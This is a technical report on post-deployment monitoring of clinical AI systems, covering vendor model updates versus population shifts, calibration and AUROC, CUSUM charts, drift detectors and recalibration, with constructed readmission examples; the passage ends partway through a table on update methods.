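# Monitoring clinical AI when both the model and the patient population change

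## What can change after a clinical AI system goes into use

Once a hospital starts using a clinical AI system, monitoring it means checking whether its outputs still match what happens to patients. Clinical epidemiologists have long done this for prediction models, which are formulas that estimate the probability of an event such as a heart attack from a patient's age, diagnoses and test results. These formulas stay the same until someone rewrites them, so when a good one becomes less accurate, the cause is usually a change in the patients, their care or their records. Many of the systems that hospitals now use are instead built on foundation models, which a supplier owns and can change while the hospital is using them. The accuracy of these systems may fall because the model has changed, because the patients, their care or their records have changed, or both.

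*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021) defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, meaning the model learns by filling in or continuing its training data, without labels from people. Large language models, which take in text and produce text, are the best-known kind. The paper also warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model, and later changes to the foundation model can also affect the models adapted from it.

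In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) used survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Among the adopters, 85% had tools from a third-party developer, 61% had tools from their electronic health record vendor, and 29% said they had developed some themselves, which most likely means they adapted a commercial model, for instance by writing their own prompts.

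A hospital can use a foundation model directly by sending it text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request output from another. Stanford Medicine Children's Health did roughly this when it built an internal chatbot on Microsoft's cloud with OpenAI's models, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A hospital can also get a model through a product it already has. Healthcare Innovation's *Epic, Microsoft Partner on Generative AI-Powered Solutions* reported an early case, in which Epic, the leading US vendor of health records software, worked with Microsoft to add OpenAI's models to that software. When the model is part of a product, at least two companies, the product's seller and the model's provider, can change what the clinician sees.

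### The parts of a deployed system

Clinicians never use a model on its own. They use a deployed system, which has these parts:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed
- the prompt, meaning the instructions that go to the model with each patient's text (the hospital may write some of them, and the vendor may add a "system prompt" that the hospital never sees)
- the retrieved records, such as the notes, results and guidelines that software fetches for the model to read
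- settings, for example how much randomness goes into the choice of words or how long an input the model accepts
- the surrounding software, from the vendor's servers and safety filters to the code that puts a number in the patient's chart
- the thresholds at which an output sets off some action

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds to the list the tools a model can call and the policy that governs its refusals. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can update weights, safety policies and servers without changing the API address, so the hospital's own code keeps running as before. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider changing how it delivers the same model and a provider putting a different model behind the same name, which look alike to the customer.

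A vendor change is any change on the vendor's side that alters the system's output for the same input. The hospital can also alter outputs by editing its prompt or changing a threshold, but it knows when it made those changes.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a hospital discharges 1,000 adults a month. When a doctor signs the discharge summary, a vendor's language model reads the patient's notes and estimates the probability that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. If the probability is 20% or more, a nurse calls the patient within two days and books an early clinic visit. The vendor hosts the model, and the hospital sees the probability and a version name.

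This scenario is realistic. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a language model that read discharge notes as physicians signed them and predicted 30-day readmission, although the health system trained and ran that model itself. The Medical Republic's *Global battle for AI hospital workflow* describes Curiosity, a model of Epic's own that forecasts readmission among other things. In *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of language models on clinical prognosis, the prompt includes a patient's details and requests the probability of readmission as a number between 0 and 1.

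### How a population can change

Some notation helps to keep the two sides apart. Let $X$ be what the system takes in about a patient (here, the notes) and let $Y$ be the outcome, 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. Write $f_0$ for the deployed system as the hospital first validated it and $f_1$ for the system after a change. Some language models answer the same note slightly differently on two runs, so strictly $f_0$ and $f_1$ differ when the same input leads to a different spread of outputs. Write $P_0$ for the old population and $P_1$ for the new one. Each is a joint distribution, meaning a full account of how often every combination of notes and outcome occurs, and it splits in two ways:

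$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

A population change is any change in patients, care, coding, measurement or record-keeping that alters the model's inputs or their relation to outcomes. Statisticians classify these changes by which factor of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes and which stays fixed.

In a covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, mention an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and then admits a different mix of patients. This is a covariate shift if patients with the same notes still have the same risk as before. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, show that a flexible model that has captured the relation correctly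 can still predict well after such a shift, whereas a model that is too simple may fit only the kinds of patients who were most common before. Even if the model still predicts well, an increase in patients with high-risk notes puts more patients above the 20% threshold and gives the nurses more calls to make.

In a prevalence shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same: the outcome becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look as they did before. An outbreak of a known disease is the usual example. Bayes' rule gives the consequence for an individual with notes $x$:

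$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} \times \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)}$$

If a disease becomes more or less common, but how often each pattern of findings occurs in patients with and without it stays the same, every patient's odds of having the disease change by the same multiple. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and used at a hospital where 20% do. The overall odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whose risk the model estimates at 10% therefore has a risk of 20%, and a patient whose risk it estimates at 30% has a risk of about 49%.

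In a concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same inputs imply a different risk. Finlayson and colleagues report that the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020 because Covid-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A prevalence shift also changes $P(Y \mid X)$, but by one common factor, whereas a concept shift can raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others. In the readmission example, a new home-care service for heart failure would lower the risk for patients whose notes mention heart failure and leave it unchanged for the others.

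Terminology for these changes varies. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of a working group at the British medicines regulator, classes both concept drift and changes to a decision threshold as "model drift". This report groups concept drift, here called concept shift, with population changes because the Michigan alert failed although nobody had changed the model. It groups a new threshold with changes to the system.

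Changes in measurement and coding can fall under any of the three kinds. Hospitals that adopt high-sensitivity assays for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, detect levels that older tests missed, so a "detectable" result no longer means what it did. Moving to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes redefines some diseases. Finlayson and colleagues also list routine updates to records software that redefine a variable without notice, and payment rules that led hospitals to document more sepsis.

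Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography equipment that slightly changed the images. An AI system for breast screening, itself unchanged, then began to recall three times as many women. The researchers class this as covariate drift because the distribution of images changed. But the women's risk of cancer had presumably not tripled, so image patterns that used to indicate a high risk now indicated a lower one, which makes this a concept shift too.

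Changes in record-keeping also affect systems that read free text. A new note template alters every input overnight. An AI scribe might do the same, and 73% of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues studied used AI to draft notes from recorded consultations. If the scribe's vendor updates it, the update changes the records that the readmission system reads, so a vendor change in one system becomes a population change for the other.

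### Discrimination and calibration

Whether these changes matter depends on how performance is measured. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher predicted risks to patients who go on to have the event than to those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

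Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes increasingly strict ways to check this.

The crudest check is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. One can express it as the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E), where the expected number is the sum of the predicted risks. One can also express it as a calibration intercept. Let $\eta$ be the log odds of a patient's predicted risk $p$, that is $\log[p/(1-p)]$. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the two regressions that analysts fit to the observed outcomes:

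$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \eta \qquad\qquad \text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha' + \beta\,\eta$$

In the left-hand model, $\alpha$ is the calibration intercept, which should be 0. A positive value means the predictions are too low on average. In the right-hand model, $\beta$ is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones). When researchers in Innsbruck tested a model for coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients, they found an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme.

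A model can have a good calibration intercept and slope and still be wrong in the middle of the risk range. A calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk across the whole range, shows these errors but requires more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. The hypothetical hospital, with 160 readmissions a month, would need more than a month of discharges, plus another 30 days to record the last outcomes.

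Now suppose the vendor updates the readmission model, and the update halves every patient's predicted odds of readmission. The table shows both versions on the same 1,000 patients, in five bands of 200. For simplicity, each version gives everyone in a band the same prediction, and the nurses' calls don't affect who is readmitted.

| Band | Predicted by $f_0$ | Predicted by $f_1$ | Readmitted | Observed risk |
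|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2.0% | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 4.2% | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 6.4% | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| 4 | 22% | 12.4% | 44 of 200 | 22% |
| 5 | 34% | 20.5% | 68 of 200 | 34% |
| All | 16% | 9.1% | 160 of 1,000 | 16% |

The AUROC is 0.72 for both versions, because halving every patient's predicted odds doesn't change their ranking, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would miss the problem. The calibration slope stays at 1, but the intercept goes from 0 to 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) and the O:E ratio from 1 to 1.76. With $f_0$ the nurses called the 400 patients in the top two bands, of whom 112 came back. With $f_1$ they call only the 200 in the top band, so the 44 patients in band 4 who come back get no call beforehand.

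The harm arises when the hospital applies its threshold, which reflects a judgement about how to weigh unnecessary calls against missed patients. Acting at 20% means accepting up to four calls to patients who would have stayed well for each call to a patient who would have come back. After the update, an output of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 33%, so the hospital is in effect accepting only two unnecessary calls, although nobody there decided to make that change.

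A model can have a high AUROC even when its predicted probabilities are too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was excellent, at 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. They add that the AUROC would not change if all the probabilities were divided by 100, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

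Overestimating risk causes overtreatment. The earlier paper on calibration compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, with nearly equal AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a 20% risk threshold, the well-calibrated QRISK2 picked out 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, picked out 206.

A pure prevalence shift can also worsen calibration without changing the AUROC. The AUROC compares patients who have the event with patients who do not, so it depends on $P(X \mid Y)$ and not on how many patients are in each group. Calibration drift, a worsening of calibration over time after deployment, can therefore continue for years while the AUROC stays steady, as it did in the kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues review.

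### Four cases

Either side can change or stay the same, which gives four cases.

| | Population unchanged ($P_0$) | Population changed ($P_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| System unchanged ($f_0$) | Neither changed: results vary only by chance | Population only: a home-care service cuts readmissions, and the old predictions are now too high |
| System changed ($f_1$) | Model only: an update halves the predicted odds for the same kind of patient | Both: the errors may add up, or cancel |

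Calibration figures alone do not show whether the model, the patients, or both have changed. If the vendor changed nothing but every patient's true odds of readmission doubled, $f_0$ would have an intercept of 0.69, the same as $f_1$ has on the old population. If the vendor's update halved the predicted odds in the same month that better home care halved the true odds, the system would look perfectly calibrated.

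Classical methods belong to the top row of the table. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 papers of methodological advice in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*. In their glossary, they attribute calibration drift to causes such as changes in case-mix or clinical practice, and they describe updating as a deliberate change to a model, made to improve its performance or add a new marker. Assuming that updates were deliberate was reasonable for a regression formula in a hospital's own software, because the formula's owner, either the hospital or someone who published the new coefficients, decided when it changed.

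Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, also question the top row. They argue that conventional models degrade because the patient population moves away from the data on which the models were trained. A general-purpose language model never had a specific clinical population to begin with, so they say we cannot assume that it will degrade. I think they are right that degradation is not inevitable, but less right about calibration.

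If readmissions halve for reasons that the notes do not mention, an unchanged language model will keep giving the old probabilities, which will be too high whatever text it learned from. Jiang and colleagues also found that NYUTron discriminated less well over time, with an AUROC of 84.1% on notes from the same period as its training data and 80.2% on later ones. However, they had fine-tuned it on notes from the health system's own patients, so its decline is weak evidence about a general model that a hospital only prompts.

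When a vendor owns the model, the vendor decides when to change it. Kellogg and colleagues note that a hospital may not always know when a vendor has updated a model's weights. The hospital may therefore have no update date to compare with the timing of a shift in its calibration figures.

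## How calibration drifts and how the drift is detected

To determine when a model's calibration shifted, a hospital has to track calibration over time and know how much drift to expect when the model is unchanged. Researchers have measured this drift mainly on old records, by fitting a model to one year's patients and comparing its predictions with the outcomes of patients in later years.

### Drift in models that nobody changed

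The best-known studies of this kind used admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from admissions in 2003 and tested each on the next nine years. Some were regressions and others used machine learning, including a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. All seven kept their discrimination but increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury.

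*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that, for the same patients, the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. By the end, a model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have predicted 124 cases for every 100 that occurred. Later patients were also older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

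A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), predicted death within 30 days, again using seven methods. It built the models on admissions from 2006 and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis that compares the models from both studies, links the growing overprediction in both sets to falling event rates.

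Some methods drifted more than others. Among the kidney-injury models, overprediction grew over the years for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. This gap opened when the associations between predictors and outcome changed. Among the mortality models, the random forest, the neural network and one regression that used a penalty to keep its coefficients small were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. Flexibility helps a model cope with covariate shift, so it probably explains part of this result, but the penalised regression was no more flexible than the other regressions. Smaller coefficients make predictions less extreme, so a change in the patients moves them less.

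Drift can be much larger than in the VA data. EuroSCORE is a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a British and Irish dataset covering 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, which is 2.7 predicted deaths for each actual one. The formula was fixed, so its average prediction rose only because the patients' recorded characteristics had shifted toward higher risk.

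These datasets are old, but recent work finds much the same. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on VA operations from 2013 and tested them on 1.57 million operations up to 2023. Calibration worsened for all three outcomes: death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days. It changed most for the readmission model, as the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. In *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, which covers more than 220,000 patients, every model showed some calibration drift.

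The right remedy depends on the form of the drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care units in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between eras. A model built on the early years still had a calibration slope near 1 on later patients, and only the intercept moved, apparently because the individual changes partly cancelled out.

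*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found calibration shifts in models of sepsis and delirium, but the shifts did not change the models' clinical usefulness, measured by weighing correct alerts against false ones. Machine learning models do not always stay better calibrated than logistic regression. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a readmission study in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The ranking of methods in the VA data is therefore a poor guide to which model will stay calibrated at another hospital. The evidence that calibration drifts while the AUROC stays stable is much stronger than the evidence for that ranking.

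### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the hospital in the readmission example discharges 250 patients a week and tests every week whether observed and predicted readmissions differ, raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If the system is perfectly calibrated, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one is

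$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%$$

The average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm, is only 20 weeks here. Pooling all the data since launch and retesting every week makes the probability of a false alarm grow more slowly, but it still approaches 1 if the testing goes on long enough.

Industrial quality control met this problem long before medicine did. Its simplest tool is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm only when a point falls far outside its usual range, commonly three standard deviations from the mean. For calibration, a suitable weekly measurement is the gap between observed and expected readmissions, divided by its standard deviation:

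$$z_t=\frac{O_t-E_t}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

$O_t$ is the number of patients discharged in week $t$ who are readmitted, and $E_t$ is the sum of the predicted risks $p_i$ of all patients discharged that week. With the original system $f_0$, the hospital expects 40 readmissions a week, with a standard deviation of about 5.5.

A wide limit prevents most false alarms but makes the chart slow to notice small, lasting errors, because it judges each week separately. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the weeks up:

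$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Each week, the chart subtracts the allowance $k$, often 0.5, so that ordinary fluctuations do not accumulate. The sum cannot fall below zero, which keeps a run of good weeks from masking a later problem. When $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, the chart raises an alarm. This version detects too many readmissions, and a second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects too few.

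In the invented figures below, the system is well calibrated for four weeks. From week 5 the true average rises to about 46 readmissions a week while the predictions still add up to 40.

| Week | Readmitted | $z_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.72 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 47 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 44 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.62 | 2.11 |
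| 8 | 43 | 0.54 | 2.15 |
| 9 | 50 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 3.86 |
| 11 | 47 | 1.26 | 4.62 |

No single week is even two standard deviations from what the hospital expected, so a three-standard-deviation chart triggers no alarm. The CUSUM passes a threshold of 4 in week 11, the seventh week of the drift. The hospital finds this out more than four weeks later, because it has to wait 30 days to see which patients return.

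The choice of $h$ trades false alarms against delay. For a one-sided chart with $k=0.5$ and roughly normal weekly fluctuations, the standard results are:

| Threshold $h$ | Average run length with no drift | Average delay for a drift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | about 335 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | about 930 weeks | 10.4 weeks |

A chart that tested each week's data separately, with its limit set to give the same average of 335 weeks between false alarms, would take about 25 weeks to detect that drift. Because 335 weeks is only an average, each chart still has about a 14% chance of a false alarm in any given year, and a hospital that runs 50 such charts should expect several false alarms a year.

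Large errors are easier to detect. If the vendor's update halves the predicted odds, the hospital expects about 23 readmissions a week but sees 40, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the expected count. The CUSUM would typically pass 4 in the second week, so most of the delay would come from the 30-day wait.

A CUSUM also depends on a good estimate of normal variation. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *A global log for medical AI*, tested a system that logs every use of a medical AI model. One of their sites was an intensive care unit in Bern that uses a model to warn of organ failure. They ran a CUSUM on the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods, with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a warning limit of 4. In early February 2026 the sum reached 0.231, just over the limit of 0.225, and then fell back. They attributed the spike to small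 numbers of patients within single periods. The limit was also unreliable, because they had estimated the standard deviation from only two periods.

### A detector that follows the calibration curve

A chart of observed minus expected events tracks only the average error. If a system overestimates risk for the sickest patients and underestimates it for the healthiest, the errors can cancel and the chart stays flat. In 2020, Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt published a detector that tracks the whole calibration curve. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) presented it as an alternative to recalibrating or refitting models on a fixed schedule, which can be inefficient and sometimes makes predictions worse.

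The detector keeps a running calibration curve and adjusts it after each patient whose outcome is known. In the simplest case the curve has the intercept and slope from the earlier regression, so that a patient whose prediction has log odds $\eta$ has an estimated true risk $q$ given by $\text{logit}\,q=\alpha'+\beta\eta$. When the outcome $y$ arrives, a method called online stochastic gradient descent moves both numbers a small step in the direction that would have made $q$ closer to $y$:

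$$\alpha'\leftarrow\alpha'+\rho\,(y-q)\qquad\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+\rho\,(y-q)\,\eta$$

If the step size $\rho$ is 0.01 and the curve currently shows perfect calibration, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% who comes back raises the curve's estimate for such patients from 20% to 20.4%. A patient with the same predicted risk who doesn't come back lowers it from 20% to 19.9%. Four patients who don't come back roughly cancel one who does, so the estimate stays near 20% as long as one in five such patients comes back. If one in three came back, the estimate would rise. A larger step makes the curve follow changes faster but also makes it more sensitive to noise, so the detector uses a procedure called Adam to adapt the step to the recent gradients.

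Each patient also yields an error, the distance between the system's prediction and the curve's current estimate. An algorithm called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, watches this stream of errors. It holds a window of recent values and tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. In the simplest version, it concludes that the errors have changed if the two averages differ by more than

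$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

where a smaller $\delta$ makes false alarms rarer. With 1,000 patients in each part and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 0.11, or 11 percentage points. That is too blunt for calibration, since the update that halves the odds of readmission produces an average error of only 7 points. Versions for practical use also take account of how little the errors vary, which in this example brings the limit down to about 2.5 points.

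The Vanderbilt group made the test one-sided, so it raises an alarm only when errors grow. But Adwin's guarantees assume independent values, and errors measured against the same slowly moving curve are not independent. A hospital would need to check the actual false-alarm rate by simulation before relying on the test.

After an alarm, Adwin discards the older part of the window. The recent patients who remain, for whom the errors look alike, are the suggested data for an update. The window's length therefore varies with the data, and analysts don't have to guess it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, on patients in hospital with Covid-19, describes why the length is hard to choose. A short window follows rapid change but may hold too few patients to fit a model, while a long one includes patients from before the change. The study used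 the latest 2,000 patients.

In the 2020 evaluation, the detector accurately identified calibration drift in both simulations and case studies. In the simulations, where the researchers knew when the drift began, the proposed windows consisted mostly of patients from after that point. Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* combines the detector with a test that selects the simplest adequate update.

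The 2025 study of VA surgery gives a better idea of how the combination behaves over a decade. The combination led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. The readmission model was recalibrated twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020. An annual schedule would have updated it in several years when no update was needed, and only once in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The updates stabilised calibration for all three outcomes. They restored classification accuracy only for readmission, where they also lowered sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients whom the model flags.

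The detector pooled all patients, and men had about nine in ten of the operations, so its results mostly reflected the men. The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women. If it had worsened only for women, the pooled curve would barely have moved. Davis and colleagues also found that this model's accuracy fell further for Black patients than for White patients. The updates improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap.

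Calibration errors in small groups are even easier to miss. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues examined an Epic model that predicts whether patients will miss appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted an average no-show rate of 31.7%, but the actual rate was 58.5%. Those appointments made up 0.07% of 2.9 million predictions, so no chart of overall calibration would have shown the error.

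### Watching the inputs instead

A hospital has the inputs immediately but must wait for outcomes. In the meantime, it can compare this week's patients and predictions with those from the system's validation. Statisticians call this input monitoring, as opposed to performance monitoring, which needs outcomes.

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how a team at Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. Twice a week, a team member checks whether the past two weeks' values of 126 input variables, and the model's predicted probabilities, differ from those in the training data. A screen lists the variables with their importance to the model, so that staff can look first at the changes most likely to matter. It marks a variable in red when a test gives a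 p-value below 0.05. At that threshold, about six of the 126 variables would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed.

One alarm at Mayo went off because the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin tests. The code was missing from the training data, so the model no longer received the results. The tests seemed to be gradually disappearing, which looked like a change in patients or in care, although doctors were still ordering them. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old variable.

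At Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, a new laboratory kit shifted a test's values in March 2023, but nobody noticed until the middle of that year. A monitor comparing each week's values with earlier ones could have flagged the shift much sooner. But the alarm would not have shown that any prediction had become harmful, because that depends on how heavily a model relies on the test.

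Suppose a new test kit raises every result by 0.3 standard deviations, and a logistic model adds 0.1 to the log odds for each standard deviation. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% then gets 20.5%, which hardly matters. If the model adds 1.0 instead, the same patient gets 25%. The patient's true risk is the same in both cases, because only the kit has changed.

Some input problems seriously distort a model's predictions. The Bern model relied partly on how recently staff had measured a patient's lactate, a marker of poor circulation. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within eight hours, its average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last result was under two hours old to 0.01 when that result was more than 22 hours old. Clinicians could have mistaken the falling score for an improvement in the patient. The earlier offline evaluation missed most of this effect because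 it excluded time points with key measurements missing.

Input monitoring can also miss a change in risk. When the new home-care service from the earlier example lowers the risk of readmission for heart failure, the discharge notes may look exactly as before, so the hospital can detect the change only from outcomes. Monitoring the predictions helps with a different problem, which is detecting changes to the model. An update that halves the odds would lower the average prediction from 16% to 9.1%, and the hospital could see that drop within days, though not what had caused it.

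### The case for formal tests, and the shortage of outcomes

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline in performance. They recommend hypothesis tests with stated error rates, so that a hospital knows in advance how often the tests will raise a false alarm or miss a real decline.

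They separate the question of whether the data have changed from the question of whether performance has got worse. For the second, let $M_0$ be a performance score before deployment, $M_1$ the score now, and $\tau$ the largest drop that the hospital considers clinically tolerable. The test compares

$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau \qquad\text{with}\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau$$

The tolerance matters because with enough patients even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant. A hospital can also test whether $M_1$ has fallen below a fixed minimum, or whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across patients has changed. A change in this pattern can reveal a failure in one group while the average holds steady.

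Dolin and colleagues prefer these tests to models that keep learning after deployment, which need a steady supply of outcomes and leave no fixed version to audit. They also consider Bayesian methods that estimate when a change occurred, but these require prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Their case for stated error rates is convincing, although a 5% error rate for one comparison no longer holds when the comparison is repeated weekly, for the reasons above. They point to sequential corrections for this problem. For example, monitors based on betting can limit the total probability of a false alarm however long monitoring continues.

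The harder objection is that outcomes are scarce and late. In the readmission example, a single one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1,550 patients with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting readmissions 14% above the predicted number. Collecting those outcomes takes six weeks of discharges plus the 30-day wait. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, such as death after surgery in the VA data, the same test would need roughly 30,000 patients. Readmissions appear in the records automatically, but if a clinician had to review each chart to establish the right answer, few hospitals could afford to review even 1,550. The outcomes may also mislead, since a nurse's call can prevent the readmission that the system predicted.

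Dolin and colleagues suggest ways to ease the shortage. Hospitals can use an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or have clinicians review the most informative cases. Stand-ins are risky because their relation to the real outcome may also drift.

The proposed sequence also saves effort by testing for a change in the data first and examining performance only if it finds one. This makes sense for a fixed model, whose performance stays stable if the patients and the relation between inputs and outcomes do. The shortcut fails when a vendor can change the model, because an update can worsen every prediction while the notes and readmissions stay the same. The first test would then find nothing, and the second would never run. Dolin and colleagues limit their argument to predictive models and leave generative ones, including large language models, to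 future work.

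## Recalibration, revision and refitting

When outcomes show that a model's calibration has shifted, its owner has to decide how much of the model to change. Changing too little leaves some patients with wrong predictions, but changing too much means estimating many parameters from a few recent patients, and the new estimates may be worse than the old ones. Statisticians developed the methods below mainly for regression models, whose owners can see and edit every coefficient.

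### What each update estimates

A logistic regression model computes the log odds of an event as a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_mx_m$$

Each coefficient $\beta_j$ is the amount that one unit of the predictor $x_j$ adds to the log odds. The smallest possible update leaves all of these alone and adds one number to every patient's log odds:

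$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

Here $a$ is the calibration intercept, which an analyst estimates from recent outcomes with the same regression as before and now uses as a correction instead of a measurement. It makes the average prediction equal the observed event rate. Estimating the slope as well gives

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+b\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

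where a $b$ below 1 makes the predictions less extreme and a $b$ above 1 makes them more so. If the errors sit in one part of the risk range, a smooth curve $f$ can replace the straight line, so that $\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=f(\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}}))$.

All three are forms of recalibration. They need only the old predictions and the outcomes, so a hospital can use them without access to the model's internals. If the corrected risk always rises with the old one, patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change.

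Revision goes inside the model and re-estimates some of its effects:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+b\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})+\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_jx_j$$

$S$ is the set of predictors whose effects seem to have changed, and $\gamma_j$ is the extra correction for each. In *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) describe doing this in two steps, first scaling all the coefficients together and then re-estimating only those that still differ. Analysts can identify these using a statistical test or expert opinion.

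Refitting keeps the same predictors but re-estimates the intercept and every coefficient. The owner can also add predictors, such as a new blood test.

| Update | Numbers to estimate | Recent data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | Predictions and outcomes |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | Predictions and outcomes |
| Flexible curve | Usually 3 to 5 | The same, with patients across the whole range of risk |
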